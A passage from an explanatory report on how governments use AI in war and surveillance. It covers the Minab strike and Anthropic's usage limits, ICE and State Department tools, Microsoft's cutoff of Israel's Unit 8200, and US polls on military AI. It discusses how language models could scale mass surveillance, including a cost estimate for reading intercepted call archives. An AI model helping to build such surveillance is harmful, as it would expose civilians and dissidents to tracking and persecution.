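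If a person approved the Minab strike, it complied with Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, however little that person checked. The limit, which Anthropic had risked its business to defend, would therefore not have prevented the strike, even if Claude had proposed the target.

In October, sources told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's report on the US government's deadliest known mistake of the war had been nearly complete for months, and that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest. Officially, the investigation was continuing. Both chambers' defence bills include language to force its release. If the advisers kept to their plan, Americans voted before they or Congress could draw their own conclusions from the report.

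### Immigration enforcement

Civilian agencies have to publish more about their use of AI than the military does. Federal rules require most of them to list their uses each year, though the lists exclude intelligence agencies and national security systems. The Department of Homeland Security published its 2025 list in January 2026. Procurement records and documents obtained by 404 Media, a technology news site, provide some of the missing information.

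| System | What it does | Kind of software | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip processing at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | Summarises and translates tips from the public | Commercial language models, not named | Official inventory |
| Mobile Fortify | Identifies a person from a photo taken on an officer's phone | Facial recognition | Official inventory and court records |
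| ELITE | Maps possible deportation targets and scores how reliable their addresses are | Mainly data matching | Leaked user guide and court testimony |
| Webloc | Searches purchased phone locations | Location database | Procurement records and named reporting |
| ImmigrationOS | Tracks cases and helps ICE choose whom to deport | Unclear | Palantir's contract |

The tip system, which Palantir provides and ICE has used since May 2025, is the clearest case of language models being used in domestic enforcement. Summarising tips can do harm even though a person still decides whether to act on them, because it lets an agency consider every tip, including malicious ones from neighbours. Without a model, an agency that receives more tips than its staff can read has to ignore many of them.

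Older kinds of software have done more visible harm than frontier models. In a lawsuit filed in January 2026, Illinois and Chicago alleged that officers had used the identification app Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times. 404 Media reported court testimony that the app had given two different names for the same woman.

Webloc, a phone-tracking tool, comes closest to the example of the protest and the million phones. ICE bought access to it in September 2025, and 404 Media reported that it can show the phones in a chosen area and follow them elsewhere. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that ICE and two other agencies had broken privacy rules when they used this kind of data. There is no public evidence that ICE passes Webloc's results to a frontier model, but the agency now has both the purchased location data and the language models described in the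 example.

Before the Pentagon dispute, contractors for federal law enforcement had already run into Anthropic's ban on domestic surveillance, according to two unnamed White House officials cited by Semafor in September 2025. The officials complained that the terms were vague. Their account suggests that someone wanted to use Claude for work that Anthropic considered surveillance, though they didn't say what that work was.

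### Visas and the records that agencies share

In March 2025 Axios, citing unnamed senior officials, reported that the State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, and to cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. The programme was called "Catch and Revoke". Reporters have not established which software it used.

University teachers sued over the arrests of foreign students and academics who had criticised Israel, and the case later revealed how people did some of the work. Peter Hatch, a senior ICE official, testified that his office had moved analysts from other duties to examine about 5,000 names, mostly from a website that lists critics of Israel. The analysts wrote reports on 100 to 200 people. In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment, and the government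 appealed.

The analysts may have dropped most of the names because they found nothing to report or because they ran out of time. With a language model, they would not have run out of time, and the court would have had fewer people like Hatch to question.

The government has also been combining records that agencies used to keep apart. In March 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing data. ICE then asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the addresses of 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. The law allows such sharing for some criminal investigations, but only if the requesting agency already has the person's address. In February 2026, a federal judge found that the IRS had broken this rule more than 42,000 times. In a separate case that month, an appeals court declined to block the sharing agreement.

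Matching names to addresses takes only a database, but a frontier model that can read all the combined records can extract far more information from them. In the litigation, courts could discover a breach and measure its size because the agencies had exchanged a defined list. A model that answers questions from a shared database would leave no such list unless someone had designed the system to keep one.

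### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

Microsoft, like Anthropic, has limited a state's use of its technology. In August 2025, Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham reported in the Guardian, in a joint investigation with two Israeli publications, that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli military, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. They drew on leaked Microsoft documents and anonymous sources in the company and Israeli intelligence. They wrote that by July 2025 the unit had about 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Some of the sources said the unit had used the calls to help choose bombing targets in Gaza.

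An hour of speech is about 12,000 tokens, so at the price Dwarkesh Patel gives for reading camera footage, a model could read transcripts of the whole archive for about $240,000. Transcribing the speech would cost more. In March 2025 the same reporters had described a language model that Unit 8200 was training on intercepted Arabic conversations, but they could not establish whether the unit had started using it.

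Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said an internal review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including those about storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. The rest of Microsoft's work for the Israeli military continued.

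Microsoft enforced its limit without seeing any of the content. Smith said the company had respected its customer's privacy and relied on its own business records. But reporters had to tell Microsoft where to look. An earlier review, in May, had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The limit also had a modest effect, because the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's cloud within days of the August report, according to the Guardian's sources.

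The argument that companies shouldn't limit a government with an electoral mandate is weaker in this case, because most of the people whose calls the unit recorded live in Gaza and the West Bank and can't vote in Israeli elections. Microsoft frustrated an elected government when it withdrew its services, but the people under surveillance had no control over that government to lose. Israel also couldn't easily punish an American company the way the Pentagon punished Anthropic.

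### Police in China and asylum officers in Britain

The statistical studies of Chinese surveillance cover only the period before frontier models, but OpenAI has since published a few examples of how these models are used. *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI*, its threat report of October 2025, describes a user with apparent links to a Chinese government body. The user asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. OpenAI banned the account and had no evidence that anyone built the system. The company benefits from showing that it catches such users, but the example still shows that a general model is useful to a repressive state, often for ordinary office work. Bans have a limited effect because a Chinese official can use a Chinese model instead.

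Britain's Home Office, which runs policing and immigration, tested a tool that used GPT-4 to summarise interviews with asylum seekers. Its *Evaluation of AI Trials in the Asylum Decision Making Process* (2025) found that the summaries saved officials 23 minutes per case. Staff removed 9% of the summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview. An official who relied on a bad summary could send someone back to danger. Campaigners can argue about this figure because it is public, but no comparable figure is public for the briefs that officers read in Maven.

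### What secrecy hides

No public record shows an American agency using a frontier model for mass surveillance of residents. How reassuring this is depends on how likely such a programme would be to become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that one exists, and an 80% chance that a secret programme would stay hidden for two years. The lack of a public record should then lower their estimate to only about 44%. If they instead put the chance of it staying hidden at 20%, their estimate should fall to about 17%. The collection of Americans' telegrams stayed secret for about 30 years, which supports the higher estimate of secrecy, though agencies today leak more and face more reporters.

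Secrecy also hides restraint. If a government lawyer blocked a proposal to profile protesters, or an analyst refused to carry it out, the public would probably never hear about it. Officials who behave well can't easily prove it, and officials who behave badly can give the same general assurances.

Officials' requests are weak evidence of how agencies actually use AI. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* (2026), citing one anonymous source, reported that Michael's last offer to Anthropic would have required it to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' location, web browsing and financial data bought from data brokers. Michael told CBS News that law and policy already barred the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance. The offer and the assurance are consistent if he does not count the analysis of purchased data as mass surveillance. Days later the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's clause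 against tracking Americans with such data, so it either had no firm plan to do this or expected to use another supplier's model.

Contracts can't establish whether an agency uses a general-purpose model for surveillance. An agency's purchase of a facial recognition app or a database of phone locations reveals something about its intentions, but an agency that already has a language model for summarising documents can use it on a new set of records without buying anything.

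## What the public and AI workers say

If a state's authority comes from its people, their wishes about how it uses AI matter too. Pollsters ran at least five surveys of Americans on the subject in February and March 2026. Most respondents wanted a person to control lethal force and did not want the government to use AI to track citizens. They were more divided over Anthropic, largely along party lines.

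### Five American polls

ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a survey of 1,976 adults by the polling company Morning Consult on 25 February, the day before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. ITIF is a technology-policy think tank that technology companies help fund. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 2,200 adults that Morning Consult conducted from 6 to 8 March for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. On the same days, Data for Progress (2026), a progressive pollster, surveyed 1,251 likely voters for the campaign group Demand Progress. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) covers 1,541 registered voters surveyed from 8 to 12 March.

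These four surveys took place online. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,397 adults, conducted from 19 to 23 March by calling random phone numbers. It had no outside sponsor. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share who answered yes or chose the first option.

| Poll | Question in brief | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
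|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | Should a person always make the final decision to use lethal force? | 79% yes | 81% yes | not given | 81% yes |
| ITIF | May AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance, or must they give the military full access? | 53–29 | 58% may restrict | not given | 43% may restrict |
| ITIF | Should the government use emergency laws to make AI companies comply? | 35–45 | 28–57 | not given | 54–29 |
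| Americans for Responsible Innovation | May the government use AI to track citizens' communications and movements continuously? | 24–62 | not given | not given | not given |
| Data for Progress | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | 39–53 | 27–67 | 27–62 | 55–36 |
| Data for Progress | Should it be able to compel access for analysing citizens' personal data? | 29–66 | 23–74 | 17–76 | 40–52 |
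| Change Research | Do you side with Anthropic or with Hegseth? | 47–31 | 78–4 | 60–17 | 14–62 |
| Quinnipiac University | Do you support the military using AI to select targets? | 36–51 | 20–72 | 36–56 | 56–27 |
| Quinnipiac University | Do you support the military using AI in surveillance for security purposes? | 45–44 | 30–60 | 44–51 | 61–23 |

Both parties want a person to make the final decision to kill, and most Republicans also support using AI to select targets. These views are compatible if software proposes a target and an officer approves it, which the Pentagon says is already the practice. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) quotes Hegseth telling senators in May that "humans make decisions". None of the poll questions covered how carefully the officer should check, so the agreement between the parties doesn't resolve the main issue raised by the strike on the school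 in Minab.

Some of the answers are also unreliable. In the survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 29% agreed that AI weapons should sometimes decide on their own to take a life, but only 13% opposed requiring a human operator's approval. The first question was worded as a yes-or-no question but offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", so some people may have misread it. Misreadings like this can distort results by much more than the survey's stated margin of error of two points.

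### How far the wording moves the answers

Support for AI surveillance was 45% in a Quinnipiac University poll and 24% in a poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, but the questions differed. Quinnipiac asked about surveillance for "security purposes" and did not say who would be watched. The other poll asked about continuous tracking of American citizens. Someone could consistently answer yes to the first question while picturing enemy ships and no to the second while picturing a neighbour's phone. The second question is closer to what Anthropic refused to allow.

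Data for Progress came closer still by mentioning location tracking, web browsing and phone records, and even Republicans opposed compelled access for that purpose. But the question doesn't distinguish people who object to the analysis itself from those who object only to forcing a company to help. The pollster also asked whether Congress should renew the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Only 12% wanted it renewed unchanged, 37% wanted it renewed only with restrictions on buying personal data, and another 37% did not want it renewed. The question described the act as allowing some surveillance without a warrant and mentioned foreign intelligence only in the act's name, which probably reduced support for renewal.

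The gap between Democrats and Republicans grew across three questions ITIF published about companies' limits, which moved from a general principle to the Anthropic dispute. Two-thirds of respondents said technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products even if the government wants to use them differently, including 73% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans. When the alternative was full military access, support for the companies fell to 53% overall and to 43% among Republicans, 15 points below Democrats. Among people who knew of the Anthropic dispute, 50% called penalising the company government overreach and 35% called it necessary for national security. In that group, 39% of Republicans called it overreach, 18 points below Democrats.

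Polling by Change Research allows a more direct comparison. The pollster first asked what should happen if an unnamed AI company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes. In response, 42% said the company should decide, 17% said the military should be able to use the technology anyway, and 23% wanted a compromise. The pollster then described the real dispute, naming Anthropic and Hegseth. Support for the company's side rose by 5 points and support for the government's side rose by 14, so the company's lead shrank from 25 points to 16. Some of this change came from the lack of a compromise option in the second question, and some probably came from Republicans recognising Hegseth. The pollster's claim that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines" is wrong, since Republicans preferred Hegseth by more than four to one.

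Other wording could favour Anthropic. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) told people that Anthropic had refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans and that the Department of War had "blacklisted" it, then asked what they thought about AI in war. The firm reported praise for Anthropic across party lines, but the poll had described the refusal in the company's terms. The department's name may also affect answers, since YouGov found in July that 61% of Americans disapproved of calling it the Department of War. By contrast, when EMI Research Solutions asked a general question about AI firms working with the government on defence, 31% were in favour, 32% against and 37% in between.

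Opinions about executive power also depend on who is president. *The New View on American Defense*, a 2026 survey by the Institute for Global Affairs, found that 32% of Republicans thought the president should seek congressional approval for military action, down 47 points from President Biden's last year. Pew Research Center compared polls on NSA surveillance from 2006, under President Bush, and 2013, under President Obama. The share who found it acceptable rose from 37% to 64% among Democrats and fell from 75% to 52% among Republicans, although the questions described different programmes. Some of the Republicans who supported Hegseth in March would probably object if a Democratic defence secretary made the same demand, and some of the Democrats who supported Anthropic might accept it.

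Campaigners have overstated several of these results. Voters were asked about compelling companies to provide access, but Demand Progress' press release *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) describes their answers as opposition to the uses themselves. Despite the title, only 32% of voters strongly disagreed with compelled access for military operations. In the survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 76% of people said they were concerned about AI surveillance, but Common Dreams' *Americans Agree* claims that 76% opposed forcing companies to hand over their technology for it. The article may have combined two polls, since Data for Progress found 76% opposition to compelled access for analysing personal data, but only among independents.

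### Who should set the limits

People can approve of Anthropic's limits without thinking that Anthropic should set them. When ITIF asked whom people trusted most with decisions about AI, 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14% chose the military, and another 14% chose AI companies. A quarter didn't know. In the survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 60% had little or no trust in the government to use AI surveillance without abusing it. When asked what the government should do if a company refuses to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, 41% said it should negotiate, 12% said it should require the company to allow those uses, and 16% said it should ban the company from doing business in the country. The other 31% were unsure.

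These answers suggest that the public would rather have someone other than the two parties to the contract set the rules. Change Research let people choose the company, the military or a compromise, and many who answered "something else" called for Congress to act. In March, Quinnipiac University found that 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Its September poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But standards for companies would not necessarily restrict the government's use of their products.

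The most comparable international poll dates from late 2020, when the polling company Ipsos asked adults in 28 countries about weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. 61% opposed their use in war and 21% supported it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the poll, which predates frontier models and the large-scale use of drones in Ukraine. In September 2026, Public First polled people in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States for Politico. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that 45% to 51% of people in each country wanted a pause in developing more powerful AI. That result doesn't show how they think governments should use existing models.

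### Employees of AI companies

Employees of Google and OpenAI backed Anthropic in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and said about half of the signatories gave their names. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 signatures by 10 March. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI employees separately asked its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to set the same two limits for Gemini.

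OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February anyway. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work, resigned over the controversy. Her resignation is stronger evidence of conviction than a signature, particularly an anonymous one, because she gave up a senior job.

Google later made its own deal with the Pentagon. A researcher at its AI laboratory DeepMind anonymously told Fortune (2026) that about a thousand people had signed a protest letter by early May. The 2018 letter against Project Maven had about 4,000 signatures. The smaller number doesn't prove that fewer employees object now, because organising has become harder. Fortune reports that Google has shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network since the 2018 letter.

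Google's parent company employs well over 150,000 people, so the signatories were less than 1% of its staff, though many employees don't work on AI. Employees who agreed with the Pentagon had less reason to write a letter once their companies were accepting its terms. The signatories' expertise is also more relevant to the limit on autonomous weapons than to the one on surveillance, because people who build AI know how models fail but have no special knowledge of what surveillance the law should allow.

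### Former military and intelligence officials

On 5 March, 35 people wrote to the leaders of the congressional defence committees to object to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* (2026) lists eight retired generals and admirals and three former secretaries of the Navy or Air Force among the signatories. The signature of one general, Michael Hayden, is notable because he is familiar with the case for surveillance, having directed the NSA when it began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

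The signatories wrote that Congress created supply chain risk designations to protect the country from foreign adversaries, and that using one against Anthropic was a "category error". They also wrote that Congress should define and enforce the limits, instead of leaving them to a contract dispute between a company and the military. The signatories therefore support Anthropic's complaint about its punishment, but they also agree with critics who say that companies shouldn't make these rules.

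Several signatories had campaigned on the subject, including Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Sean Vitka, executive director of Demand Progress. Both organisations published their polls within days of the letter. Other former national security officials later supported Anthropic in the appeals court.

Scott Rutter, the retired army officer who criticised Anthropic in Small Wars Journal, also wanted statutes, so he disagreed with the letter more about Anthropic than about who should make the rules.

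### Why a poll can't settle the matter

Most people answered these questions with little information. In the February survey for ITIF, 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the Anthropic dispute. A poll by YouGov and the Institute for Global Affairs, reported in Mother Jones, found that six months into the war with Iran, only 8% had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI there. Mother Jones also reports that almost two-thirds had heard "only a little" and four in ten "nothing at all". These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least one is wrong or the groups overlap.

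More news coverage would help, but it wouldn't reveal classified uses of AI. *Half of young American adults view Israel as an enemy* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that the Reagan Institute, a conservative policy organisation, surveyed 2,508 people from 4 to 12 November. *Jumătate dintre tinerii americani cred că statul Israel e inamic al SUA* (Vlădescu, 2026) reports that Americans had become more sceptical of military AI. They had to form that opinion without the Pentagon's findings on AI and the Minab strike.

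A majority may also accept surveillance that it expects to target other people. None of the 2026 questions about surveillance was specifically about immigrants, Muslims or people at a particular protest. In a national poll in March 1942, 93% of Americans approved of moving Japanese immigrants who were not citizens away from the Pacific coast, and 59% thought the government should also move Americans of Japanese descent. The removal was unjust despite this support, and Congress formally apologised for it in 1988.

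The answers cast doubt on Hegseth's claim to be acting for the American people against "unelected tech executives", since more people opposed compelling the companies than supported it. But a defence secretary's authority to choose suppliers comes from statutes and an elected president, and he keeps it even when most respondents disagree with him. He would also have had to follow the Privacy Act if they had agreed. Respondents can support "meaningful human judgment" without deciding what it means, but legislators who want to require it have to define it, hear from the officers who would apply it, and defend the result at the next election.
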